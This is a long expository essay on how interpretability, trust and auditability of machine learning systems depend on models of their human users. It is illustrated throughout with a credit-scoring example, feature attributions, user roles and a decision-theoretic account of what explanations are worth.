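# Modelling human users when defining trust, auditability and interpretability of machine learning systems

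## Systems, users and user models

A machine learning system is a computer program that learns from data how to turn inputs into outputs, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Banks use such systems to score loan applications, and hospitals use them to read scans. Many of these systems are hard to understand even for the people who built them. Researchers in explainable AI, also called interpretable machine learning, try to make their outputs understandable. These researchers constantly use the words "interpretable", "trustworthy" and "auditable". Each word involves a person as well as a system, because somebody has to understand the system, somebody depends on it, and somebody has to check what its makers claim about it.

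Whether a machine learning system is trusted, auditable or interpretable depends on the person involved, so one line of work describes that person explicitly. A *user model* is a description of a person precise enough to predict what they will believe or do, given what they see. "User" here means anyone who uses a system, checks it or is affected by its decisions, including developers and auditors.

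### One credit-scoring model and four people

Credit scoring is a convenient example because lenders have long used models that a person can read. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues, 2020) compares several models on public data about 10,459 customers who had applied for a credit line secured on their homes. The data include 23 features of each customer's credit history, and the task is to predict whether the customer fell more than 90 days behind on payments within a 24-month period. One of the models is a scorecard, which awards points for each feature and adds them up. Others, such as a gradient boosting model that combines thousands of small decision trees, are impossible to read through. The complex models were only slightly more accurate than the scorecard on these data. Suppose a lender runs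 one of these complex models, and four people have to deal with it.

The developer wants to know how the score behaves across all applicants and where it goes wrong. For a developer, the model is interpretable if they can find what in it produced a bad prediction. Trusting the model means expecting its accuracy on past customers to hold for new ones, and the model is auditable if a colleague can rebuild it from the documentation and get the same scores.

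A loan officer sees one application at a time, along with the model's recommendation. Bücker and colleagues write that the officer should be able to understand the key features behind a decision well enough to contest it. The officer can also look at similar applicants whom the model also approved, an approach that Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) describe in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*. The officer's trust in the model shows when their own reading of the file differs from the recommendation and they have to choose between the two. For the officer, auditing means checking one recommendation against one file.

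The applicant has the most at stake and the least access to the system. A refused applicant wants to know the main reasons and what they can do about them, and information that helps the developer may be useless for this. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) gives the example of telling an applicant that their credit score resembled that of another refused customer, which might help an engineer but is of almost no use to the applicant. For the applicant, trust mostly means accepting the lender's decision as the result of the same rules that apply to everyone else. The system is auditable for them if they can find out whether the lender's record of them is correct and challenge the decision.

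European data protection law gives people a right to contest decisions based solely on automated processing. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes a case about the credit agency SCHUFA in which the EU's Court of Justice held that this provision can also cover a score from an outside agency if the lender "draws strongly" on it. So the applicant's legal position depends partly on how the loan officer uses the score.

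Auditors care about the whole model and its past decisions. They tend to find logistic regression, the statistical method behind most scorecards, interpretable because they already know it, so this judgement reflects their training as much as the method. Their own trust matters less than whether other people's trust is justified, and their ability to assess that depends on the information they receive. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes a scoring model with a readable part and an opaque part, so only some borrowers receive a fully explainable decision. Two lenders could report the same ratio of approval rates between groups while one sends a disadvantaged group to the opaque part far more often, and an auditor who receives only those ratios could not detect the difference. In the study's data, the share of borrowers sent to the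 opaque part differed by 18 percentage points between rural and urban borrowers, 32 between those with little schooling and those with more, and 22 between Ugandans and Kenyans.

### Notation and kinds of explanation

The input *x* is the applicant's features and the model is *f*, so the output is *ŷ = f(x)*. An explanation *e* is information about why the system gave that output. Some method *g* computes it from the input, the output and the model: *e = g(x, ŷ, f)*. The user is also a function, *h*, which takes what the person sees and returns a prediction, a belief or an action. *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) uses this notation for a task in which people guess the model's output, so a user who understands the model well has *h(x, e) ≈ f(x)*. For the loan officer, *h* might return "approve", and for the auditor, a verdict on one of the lender's claims. The inputs to *h* also vary,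 since the officer may have met the applicant and know things that are not in *x*, while the developer can inspect *f* directly.

The most common explanations are *feature attributions*, which score how much each input feature raised or lowered the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, one of the two dominant methods. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Features with large coefficients count as important. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that these explanations carry some uncertainty, because the linear model depends on which copies LIME happens to draw.

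SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value from game theory. It considers adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in output that each feature brings. SHAP attributions add up to the output exactly, which LIME's do not:

*f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ*

Here *φᵢ* is the attribution of feature *i*. *The Explanation Game* (2019) defines *φ₀* as a reference value, typically the model's average output or its output for some baseline input. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of attributions of this form satisfies three reasonable conditions. However, the proof assumes a choice of what the model should output when a feature is missing, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that different choices lead to different attributions.

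A scorecard is a simpler example of the idea. The table uses points from the scorecard of Bücker and colleagues for an invented applicant. The real scorecard has sixteen features, but to keep the table small, it shows only five, and the other eleven add no points in this example.

| Feature | Applicant's value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | 385 |
| Credit bureau's own risk estimate (higher is safer) | 70 | −2 |
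| Average age of accounts | 90 months | +8 |
| Share of revolving credit limit in use | 65% | −13 |
| Share of accounts never overdue | 90% | −4 |
| Time since last late payment | 12 months | −8 |
| **Score** | | **366** |

The points for each of these features average near zero across the customers in the data, so one can read them directly as attributions relative to a typical customer. A score of 500 means odds of 50 to 1 that the customer will pay on time, and every additional 20 points double the odds. A score of 366 therefore means roughly a two-in-three chance of serious arrears. A lender that approves scores of 385 and above would reject this customer.

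Other kinds of explanation would present the same refusal differently:

- A *rule* states conditions that lead to an outcome, such as "refuse if more than 59% of the limit is in use and the last late payment was under 18 months ago".
- An *example* is a similar past case, with what the model or the customer did.
- A *counterfactual* is a small change to the input that would have altered the decision. Had this applicant been using 26% of the limit, that feature would have earned +8 points instead of −13, and the total of 387 would have been enough.

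The attribution table does not show the counterfactual. A reader can see from the −13 that heavy use of credit hurt this application, but not that cutting it to 55% would gain 10 points or that cutting it to 26% would gain 21. People often fail to notice such gaps. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a credit model trained on the same public data. The participants mostly read correctly what an explanation contained, but when they wanted information it lacked, they often made up a plausible answer without realising it. One misreading the paper describes is taking a negative score to mean that the feature should go up, which would lead this applicant to borrow more. That mistake cannot be predicted from *f* and *e* without a description of *h*.

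### A model of the user is not the user's mental model

The applicant's picture of how the score works is a *mental model*. The lender's designers may also have a description of the applicant, called a *user model*. In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman used symbols to distinguish the two. If *t* is the system, *M(t)* is the user's mental model of it, and *C(M(t))* is the scientist's conception of that mental model, or "a model of a model".

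Norman observed people thinking aloud as they did sums on pocket calculators. They pressed the clear button several times before each problem, even on machines that did not need clearing, and explained that a press sometimes doesn't work or that there were several registers to clear. The habit was reasonable because it worked on every calculator and saved them from remembering how the machines differed. But nobody could have predicted it from a correct description of the machine, and Norman concluded that finding out what mental models people have requires observing them.

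A user model can accurately describe a user's mistaken mental model of the system. Suppose the applicant believes that the score depends on income, but the scorecard has no income feature. A designer who knows about this belief can correctly predict that the applicant will respond to the refusal by sending payslips. A designer can also wrongly assume that an applicant misunderstands the scorecard. A user model may include facts about users that are not part of any mental model of the system, such as how many features a person can keep in mind at once.

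*Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a 1987 report for the US National Research Council, objected that authors used "mental model" for both. It also distinguished models of what the user does know from models of what the user *should* know, a distinction that still causes problems. An explanation that a designer has tested only against the second kind may work badly for users who know less than the model assumes.

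### Kinds of user model, from the least detailed to the most

The simplest user model is a role with goals attached. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) sort people by what they do with a system and derive from each role what the person will want to know. This requires knowledge of the organisation but no behavioural data, and it can guide which kind of explanation to offer. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024) automates the choice of explanation for credit approval, matching data scientists with rules, loan officers with typical past customers, and customers with the factors that would change their result. A model of this kind cannot predict whether the loan officer will then make better decisions.

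An *ideal reasoner* makes the best decisions possible with the information it has. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) specifies what such a model requires: the available actions, the possible states of the world, a utility for each action in each state, and the joint probability distribution of states and information, estimated from past cases with known outcomes. The reasoner updates by Bayes' rule on its information and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose the lender gains one unit when a customer pays on time and loses one when the customer does not. With a two-in-three chance of arrears, approving the applicant in the table has an expected value of about −0.35 and refusing has a value of zero, so the ideal officer refuses. The model cannot predict what a real officer will do, because none of the data come from watching users, but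 no officer with the same information can do better on average than the ideal one.

One way to predict people's actual choices is to record what they saw and what they chose, then fit a statistical model, such as a decision tree or a small neural network, to those records. The fitted model can predict what similar people will choose in the same task, but it does not explain why, so it gives little basis for guessing what would happen if, for example, a lender replaced an attribution table with a counterfactual explanation.

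Cognitive models try to explain how users reason about a machine learning model's outputs. In the one that Rawshan and colleagues built, a simulated person stores past cases, forgets the older ones, and compares new cases with the rest on only a few features. The researchers first identified the strategies people use by having 20 students think aloud while guessing a machine learning model's outputs. They then fitted the cognitive model's parameters to the recorded guesses of 335 people online. The cognitive model can predict particular mistakes, and it can be run on conditions that no one has yet tested with people, such as a table with nine features instead of five. The researchers treat the results of those runs as hypotheses for later user studies.

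The last kind of user model is a language model prompted to play the person. Its data are whatever goes into the prompt. *PRISM-X* (2026) gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, a description of their values in their own words, and the instructions they had written for their ideal chatbot. Only this kind of user model can produce nearly any response a person can, from a rating to a whole conversation, but its responses may differ from the person's. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, argue that such models may rank explanations correctly by usefulness even when their average scores and the spread of their answers do not match those of people. But Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that language models predicting a text classifier's outputs relied mainly on prior knowledge of the task, and that explanations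 changed their predictions only a little. A language model playing our applicant could have the same problem. It has probably already learned that heavy borrowing and a recent late payment lead to refusals, and could predict this one without using the points.

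## Interpretability as a relation between a system and a person

People often call a scorecard interpretable and a gradient boosting model a black box, as if these were facts about the programs alone, like their file size. Many researchers disagree. They think that "Is it interpretable?" is an incomplete question, just as "Is it far?" is incomplete until somebody says from where. Their argument has four premises:

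1. To call a system interpretable is to say that somebody can understand it.
2. People want to understand a system for some purpose that its accuracy score does not already serve.
3. People who deal with the same system have different purposes and need different information.
4. People with the same purpose differ in what they already know, so the same information can help one of them and be lost on another.

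If these are all true, a system can be interpretable to one person for one purpose and opaque to someone else. A judgement about interpretability is therefore incomplete if it specifies neither the person nor the purpose.

### Why people ask for interpretability

A widely used definition of interpretability, from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), includes a person. It calls a system interpretable if it can explain or present things "in understandable terms to a human". The paper also notes that nobody demands explanations from the software that sorts mail by postal code or keeps aircraft from colliding, because either mistakes have minor consequences or engineers have tested the system so thoroughly that people accept its output. People demand explanations when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete. For example, a lender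 may want a fair model without being able to list everything that fairness rules out. If the lender could write each requirement as a test, it could run the tests instead of asking for an explanation.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, also traces the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between what a model's training optimises and what people care about once it is in use. In one of his examples, credit scoring, borrowers can lower the share of their credit limit in use by asking for a higher limit, without changing their spending. If the lender made the limit two and a half times as large, the applicant from the previous section would go from using 65% of it to using 26%, which would be enough for approval with the same debt. Accuracy on past customers does not reveal this weakness, but a person who can read the scorecard may spot it.

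Lipton also argues that "interpretable" covers several different properties. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training method, for instance whether it provably arrives at a single solution. *Post-hoc* explanations, such as similar past cases, may tell people something useful without revealing the mechanism. How much time is reasonable depends on the person, and Lipton concludes that no type of model is interpretable by nature, since a long enough rule list is harder to follow than a small neural network.

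Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the ways of testing interpretability into three levels:

- *Application-grounded* tests use real users and real tasks. Loan officers might decide on actual files with and without an explanation, while researchers count their errors.
- *Human-grounded* tests use simpler tasks, often with lay people, who might choose the better of two explanations or predict the model's output.
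- *Functionally grounded* tests use no people. Researchers measure a stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of rules.

The last level requires few resources, but it depends on the other two. Having fewer rules counts as an improvement only if someone has shown that people understand short lists more easily. Such measures are also hard to compare across kinds of model, since it is unclear whether a model with few features is more interpretable than one that relies on a few typical examples.

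### Six roles in one lending decision

Tomsett and colleagues distinguish six roles a person can have in relation to a system. One of their scenarios is a loan application, so the roles apply directly to the credit example.

| Role | In the credit example | What they want to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | The developers, and the firm that owns the model | How to make the model more accurate, cheaper or less biased |
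| Operators | Staff who enter the application and receive the score | Whether they entered the right data, and what to pass on |
| Executors | Whoever decides how the lender acts on scores | Whether those decisions are good ones |
| Decision-subjects | The applicant | Why the lender refused, and how to challenge or change that |
| Data-subjects | Past customers whose records trained the model | How their data affect other people's results |
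| Examiners | Regulators and the financial ombudsman | Whether past decisions followed the rules |

In their version, customer-facing staff are only operators, because senior colleagues have already set the lending rule. A loan officer who can overrule the score is both operator and executor.

Data-subjects never see an output, so explanations of individual decisions don't help them. They may want to know what would happen if the lender deleted their record. Deleting it would immediately change a model that compares each applicant with stored past customers, but it wouldn't change a neural network until somebody retrained it. Examiners need any explanation they generate today to be identical to the one the applicant received at the time. LIME can give a different explanation because it draws its altered copies at random, unless the lender keeps the original explanation or a way to repeat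 the draw.

These interests can also conflict. An explanation that lets applicants raise their scores without becoming safer borrowers helps the applicants but harms the lender.

Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*, sort people by their goals instead of their jobs and distinguish three kinds of understanding. People affected by a decision need to know which changes to the input would have altered the output. Those who work with the system need to know what it is for and when it performs acceptably. Engineers need to know the inner workings because they have to change them. For example, someone can know that a program computes *x² − y²*, and predict every output, without knowing whether it squares both numbers and subtracts or multiplies *x + y* by *x − y*. An engineer fixing a rounding error needs to know which method the program uses, but a person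 affected by the output does not.

Zhou and Danks are concerned with what people need given their goals, whether or not the system seems intelligible to them, so interpretability can be relative to a person without being a matter of opinion. For example, an applicant who feels satisfied with an explanation but draws the wrong conclusion about what to change still lacks what they need.

Interpretability depends on a person's background knowledge as well as their goals. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, treat explainability as a process in which a person comes to understand something by reasoning about information from the system using what they already know. A lender's secret scoring model, for example, may be a black box to everyone except the people who built it. Sokol and Flach therefore place systems on a spectrum of opacity, and want researchers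 to judge explanations by how much understanding the intended audience gains. Any account of explainability must include people's limited knowledge and attention, since an explanation computed from the input and the model adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both.

### A formula with a person in it

Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *TIP*, turn the relation into a formula. They start with a *target model*, *M*, which may be a simple program or a human being, and measure its expected error *e(M)* on some task. A procedure then passes information to the target, for example by teaching it something learned from a more complex model. The result is an improved target, *M′*. The procedure is δ-interpretable relative to that target if

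*e(M′) ≤ δ · e(M)*

A smaller δ means a more useful procedure. Suppose a new loan officer misjudges 20 of every 100 files, but 15 after studying rules drawn from the lender's complex model. The rules are δ-interpretable for that officer with δ = 0.75. An experienced colleague who already knew everything in the rules would make as many errors as before, so δ = 1 for them.

The target must also remain the same kind of thing. If it is a linear model, the procedure may change its weights or its choice of features, but cannot add interactions between features, because a linear model cannot use them. *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures* (2017), a workshop version, denotes the improved target by *M(I)*, where *I* is the information it received. The restriction to the same kind of target is harder to apply to people, since nobody can list every judgement a loan officer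 could learn to make.

Dhurandhar and colleagues describe a semiconductor engineer who used a rule list to improve a manufacturing process, with success measured by the yield of silicon wafers. In experiments on handwritten digits, they used a simple program as the target and found that the most complex model was not always the best teacher. How much the target improved depended partly on how much more complex the teacher was. This fits the relational view, because how well a teacher works can depend on the target.

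But the formula measures usefulness, and an explanation can be useful without being true. If a false account of the complex model made the officer more careful, errors would fall and so would δ. In another of the paper's examples, the task is to explain how a model classifies book reviews, and the measure is whether the informed target picks out the words that people expect to matter. An explanation can do well on that measure by confirming what readers already believe, so it may not reveal that the model relies on something else.

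### Making sense of an output and knowing how it arose

Psychology also distinguishes between finding an output useful and knowing how it was produced. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Broniatowski (2021) defines *interpretability* as a person's ability to make sense of an output in light of their goals and background knowledge, and *explainability* as the ability to describe the mechanism that produced it. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that a program detected irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation is that the driver should visit a mechanic.

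For the refused applicant, an explanation in this sense is the column of points that adds up to 366. An interpretation is that the lender sees a high risk of missed payments, mostly because of heavy borrowing and a recent late payment. ("Explanation" here means a detailed picture of the mechanism, which is narrower than its usual sense.)

The distinction comes from fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of how people process numbers and text. According to the theory, people store a precise version of what they see and, separately, a simple "gist" of what it means to them. They prefer to base decisions on the gist. More detail about how a system works therefore does not necessarily improve the gist, and people differ in which version they rely on. Broniatowski concludes that no single measure of interpretability suits everyone, though one might suit a particular audience if researchers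 know how skills and traits vary within it.

Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020), in *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning Systems*, looked for this separation in people's ratings of their own experience. They recruited 86 people, including data scientists and specialists in subjects such as botany and conflict studies, to try software that builds machine learning models automatically. Only 43 completed a test and the follow-up survey. The researchers combined the survey questions into 39 items and ran a factor analysis, which finds groups of items that people tend to answer alike. Items about making sense of the results mostly formed one group, and items about how the system made its predictions formed another. The correlation between the two groups was 0.33, so people who felt they understood the results were only somewhat more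 likely to feel they knew how the system produced them.

The study only weakly supports the distinction. It had 43 participants, which is few for grouping 39 items, and the explainability group accounted for only 5% of the variation in answers. One item asked whether people could explain the reasoning behind the model's predictions, which is nearly the definition of explainability, yet it was tied more closely to the interpretability group (0.64 against 0.54). Participants also rated themselves, so the study cannot show whether those who reported understanding the results actually did.

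The study also found that, among the 38 people who completed a second questionnaire, those who scored higher on tests of numeracy and of resisting tempting wrong answers reported making more sense of the results. Gleaves and colleagues had expected self-rated data science expertise to predict this too, but it did not. Nothing they measured significantly predicted whether people felt they knew how the system worked.

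### The case for leaving the user out

A definition that depends on people is expensive to apply, and the answer may change with every new group of participants. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, propose a definition that analysts can check by calculation. They begin by describing a simplified reader, who has a fixed vocabulary, attaches a definite meaning to each word and can do only a limited amount of computation. They then state what this reader needs, as three conditions on the model:

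- *Shared concepts.* If a change to the input raises a concept in the reader's judgement, it must also raise the model's score for that concept. When the loan officer thinks that one applicant is deeper in debt than another, the model has to rank the two the same way.
- *Dependence on those concepts alone.* If a change *g* leaves every shared concept as it was, the output must stay the same: *f(g·x) = f(x)*. Two applicants who match on every concept get the same score, whatever their postcodes.
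- *Manageable combinations.* The model may combine concepts only in ways that the reader can follow. For a reader who can handle straight lines, this means that *f(c) = ½[f(c + d) + f(c − d)]* for every step *d*. Linear functions satisfy the equation, and a squared term breaks it.

Once somebody has fixed these premises, whether a model meets the conditions is a mathematical question. Barbiero and colleagues call this part of interpretability "user-agnostic" and say it needs no user study. They leave the choice of premises and the way designers present the model's behaviour to users.

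This approach can establish things that user studies would probably miss. Barbiero and colleagues asked the language model Qwen2.5 for answers with written reasoning, and measured how far the answers depended on that reasoning. On a scale where 0 means complete dependence and 1 means none, the results were above 0.8. Readers could find such reasoning clear and convincing, and their ratings would not show that the answer hardly depended on it. A user study also covers only the inputs its participants see, while a condition built into a model's architecture holds for every input.

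Broniatowski summarises a more practical argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Rudin objects to explaining a complex model with a second, simpler one, because the simple model may be accurate near one case without showing where it becomes inaccurate. When the stakes are high, Rudin would use a simple model from the start. If the lender's model is itself a scorecard, the scorecard cannot misdescribe it. On the public credit data, complex models were only slightly more accurate than a scorecard, so the lender would lose little by using the scorecard.

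Both arguments rely on *faithfulness*, which means that an explanation correctly describes what the model does. Faithfulness depends on the explanation *e* and the model *f*, but not on the user *h*. If an explanation attributes a refusal to late payments when the model used only the postcode, it is wrong no matter who reads it or how much it helps them. This is a serious objection to any definition based on usefulness alone, including the δ formula, because a helpful but false explanation would mislead an auditor looking for discrimination.

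Still, someone has to decide what an explanation should be faithful to. An account of how *x² − y²* responds to its inputs can be correct without correctly describing the steps of the calculation. The applicant needs the first kind of accuracy and the engineer needs the second, so the choice of test depends on the user even though the test itself does not. Rudin's definition of an interpretable model also mentions a person, but only as one option. The model's form must make it "either useful to someone" or consistent with knowledge of the domain, such as a rule that more late payments never lower the estimated risk.

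Barbiero and colleagues concede more in The Standard Interpretable Model. They call interpretability "inherently subjective" and compare their premises to Euclid's postulates, which one can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry. Their simplified reader is a user model in the sense of the previous section. The disagreement is therefore more about how much one can settle after describing a person than about whether interpretability involves one.

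### A short rule list in unfamiliar words

Suppose the lender replaces its scorecard with three rules, written in the jargon of a credit bureau:

- If net revolving burden exceeds 59% and the last delinquency was under 18 months ago, refuse.
- Otherwise, if fewer than 80% of trades were never delinquent, refuse.
- Otherwise, approve.

"Net revolving burden" is the share of the credit limit in use, and a "trade" is a credit account. The loan officer knows these terms, but the applicant does not and might think a trade is a purchase of shares.

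The lender gives both readers the rules, with the applicant's figures beside each term: 65%, 12 months and 90%. Both can work out in seconds that the answer is "refuse". The list is short, so it passes a functionally grounded test, and both readers can simulate it, so it passes a human-grounded one. But if researchers asked the applicant how to get approved next time, the applicant could not say. Both readers have the same model, but only one can use it, as the relational view predicts.

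Rudin's side can reasonably reply that the rules are faithful because they are the model, and that the applicant's difficulty is with the wording. A glossary would fix that without changing the model, but it could not fix an explanation that misdescribes the model. This is right about credit jargon, but definitions do not always help so much. Broniatowski notes that a simple model of pneumonia risk requires readers to know the term "hematocrit". A patient who learns that it means the proportion of red cells in the blood may still not know whether their own figure is worrying.

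The Standard Interpretable Model leads to the same conclusion as the relational view here. Its first condition requires the model and the reader to share concepts. The applicant does not have the model's concepts, so the list is not interpretable for the applicant, however short it is. Barbiero and colleagues criticize linear models and decision trees in general for relying on the assumption that readers understand the inputs. Their method requires no experiment to judge the list, provided that somebody already knows which words applicants understand.

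Defenders of the relational view can accept much of this. One can check without any applicants whether the rules are the real model or whether the output also depends on something unlisted. Some human limits are also so widely shared that naming the reader adds little, just as the word "edible" on a food label needs no species named because all its readers are human. Nobody can follow a rule with a thousand conditions, and Lipton himself thinks that disagreement about what a person can reasonably work through might span only several orders of magnitude.

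Formal results, in turn, hold only for the user they model, who may differ from real users. If the lender wrongly assumes that applicants know what a trade is, the rule list will still pass every calculation, and the lender will discover the mistake only by watching applicants try to use the rules.

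## What an explanation is worth to an ideal user and to a real one

Suppose a loan officer has an applicant's complete file and knows exactly how often people with such a file repay. This officer would learn nothing new about the applicant's chances from a table of attributions. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this claim, so explanations can improve people's decisions only because people fall short of this ideal officer in some way. Their framework also measures how much an explanation could improve decisions in a given task, and how much of that improvement real people achieve.

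### Scoring decisions with and without information

An ideal user, or ideal reasoner, faces a *decision task*, which consists of actions *a*, states *s*, utilities *u(a, s)* and probabilities. The state is whatever the person is unsure about. For a loan officer, it is whether the applicant will repay, and for an auditor, it could be whether a company trained its model on toxic comments. A *signal*, *v*, is everything the person sees before deciding, which can include the file, the model's output and an explanation.

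Without a signal, an ideal user has to treat every case alike, and picks the action that does best on average. Its expected score is the *rational baseline*:

*R(∅) = maxₐ Σₛ p(s) · u(a, s)*

With a signal, the ideal user can pick the best action for each value of *v*. The average score is the *rational benchmark*, the ceiling for anyone with the same signal:

*R(V) = Σᵥ p(v) · maxₐ Σₛ p(s | v) · u(a, s)*

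Both measures come from *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023), which applies them to experiments on how people read charts. The difference between them, *R(V) − R(∅)*, is the signal's *value of information*.

For example, suppose 60% of applicants repay, and the lender again gains or loses one unit on each loan. Approving everybody earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per applicant and refusing everybody earns nothing, so the baseline is 0.2. Now suppose the officer learns whether each applicant is in the upper half, where 90% repay, or the lower half, where 30% do. The ideal officer approves the upper half, earning 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on each, and refuses the rest. Averaged over all applicants, this gives a benchmark of 0.4, so the value of information is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.

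### Why the ideal user gains nothing

Proposition 1 of the paper concerns an explanation *e* that some method computes from the input *x* and the output *ŷ*. It states that adding the explanation leaves the benchmark where it was:

*R(X, Ŷ, E) = R(X, Ŷ)*

The proof takes only a few steps.

1. An ideal user who has the explanation can ignore it, so having it cannot lower the score. This gives *R(X, Ŷ, E) ≥ R(X, Ŷ)*.
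2. Now write down the best action for every combination of input, output and explanation.
3. An ideal user who has only the input and the output can run the explanation method, get the same *e*, and look up the action on that list. This gives *R(X, Ŷ) ≥ R(X, Ŷ, E)*.
4. Both inequalities can hold only if the two scores are equal.

Guo and colleagues derive the result from a theorem David Blackwell proved in 1951. One signal is a *garbling* of another if somebody could produce it from the other without knowing the state, perhaps by adding random noise. Blackwell showed that the original signal is then at least as good as the garbled one for every utility function. An explanation is a garbling of the input and the output. Since garbling can include noise, the argument also covers LIME, whose random draws are independent of whether the applicant will repay.

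The model's output is itself a garbling of the input, so an ideal user with the file doesn't need the model either. An ideal user already knows the true chance of repayment for every possible file, which is what the lender built the model to estimate.

Step 3 assumes that the user can run the explanation method, and most methods need access to the model. This doesn't matter when the state is repayment, because a user who knows the true chances doesn't need the model. It matters when the question is about the model itself, such as when a refused applicant wants to know what would get them approved. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who doesn't know the model but knows which family of functions it belongs to. The paper calls an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could predict for other inputs.

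For a linear model, one output and its gradient (how fast the output changes with each feature) determine every other prediction. But if the model could be any differentiable function, the gradient at one point is compatible with any predictions on a finite sample of other inputs, because the function can bend right next to that point. SHAP attributions are similarly uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, but become informative once the user knows a limit on the depth. So a user can learn something about an unknown model from an explanation, provided they have some assurance that the model is simple.

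### Stating the user's limits

Calling an explanation helpful for a decision about the world assumes that its user has limits. Guo and colleagues want developers of explanation methods to state those limits by describing how they expect a person to use the explanation. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) had already used decision theory to argue that the right explanation depends on who requests it and why. Proposition 1 adds that explanations of this form have no value to an ideal user.

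The paper describes two kinds of limited user who might benefit from an explanation. A *misinformed* user effectively works from a blurred copy of the file, and may find it easier to learn how the explanation relates to the outcome than how the whole file does. A *misoptimising* user knows the probabilities but chooses partly at random, so better actions are more likely but not certain. An explanation may help this user judge whether the model's output is correct, and therefore how much to rely on it. A user who does not know how features or outputs relate to repayment would gain nothing from an attribution table, because they could not tell whether it was sensible. They would need to be told directly how likely the output is to be correct.

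Proposition 1 has a counterpart in information theory, the *data processing inequality*, by which no calculation on a signal can add to what it reveals about something else. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to what an observer can compute, and find that by this measure it "can be created through computation". *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops the same idea for training data. A simple program can generate patterns that an observer with limited computing power has to learn from scratch, although one with unlimited computing power could have worked them out. An explanation can similarly help a user by doing a calculation that the user could not have done.

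### Ten fields, one of which matters

A hypothetical lender's files each have ten yes-or-no fields and a cover that gives the type of loan. There are ten types, each with its own deciding field. The applicant repays if that field is "yes" and doesn't if it is "no". Every field is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", whatever the others are. The explanation is a pointer, such as "look at field 7", that a program works out from the cover.

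The ideal user knows which field goes with which type and is always right, with or without the pointer. A second user doesn't know this and has time to read only one field, which they pick at random. One time in ten they pick the deciding field and are right. The other nine times they are right by chance half the time, so their accuracy is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. With the pointer, they read the deciding field and are right every time. A third user reads all ten fields but doesn't know which one matters, so they go with the majority and toss a coin to break ties.

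| User | Right without the pointer | Right with it | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Reads one field at random | 55% | 100% | 45 |
| Reads all ten, follows the majority | 62% | 100% | 38 |

The pointer is the same in every row, so nobody could work out its value to a user from the pointer and the lender's program alone. The form of the explanation matters too. A full attribution table, with a score for each field, would give the third user the answer. The second user would still be right only 55% of the time if they could read only one line of the table, because nine lines in ten would show that a field had no effect.

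### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues define three quantities, which they recommend calculating in order:

- The *theoretic value* is *R(X) − R(∅)*, the most that anyone could gain from the information in the input. In the ten-field example, it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
- The *human-complementary value* is *R(X) − R(A)*, where *A* stands for the decisions that people make without the explanation. It measures how much useful information in the input those decisions leave unused. For the user who reads one field, it is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45.
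- The *behavioural value* is the average score of real people who have the explanation minus the average score of people who don't. Researchers estimate it with a randomised experiment. For the same user, it would be 0.45.

The name "theoretic value of explanation" is a little misleading, since the formula contains no explanation. Hullman stresses in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that this ceiling is a property of the task and is the same for every explanation method. If it is low, even perfect use of each file barely beats treating all applicants alike, and an experiment on that task will reveal little about any explanation. A developer can check this before recruiting participants.

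*R(A)* is the score of an ideal user who sees only people's decisions, not the accuracy of the people themselves. If a loan officer were wrong every time, the ideal user would do the opposite and be right every time, so *R(A)* would be 1. The officer's decisions would contain all the information in the file, but the officer would need to learn how to use it. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), which measures information in a similar way, notes that this approach does not require real people to reason like the ideal user.

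Guo and colleagues also measure an explanation's value to an ideal user who sees it without the input. The pointer scores zero on this measure, because "look at field 7" gives no information about repayment to somebody who cannot open the file. A low score therefore doesn't show that an explanation is useless, since it may still help people use the input when they have it.

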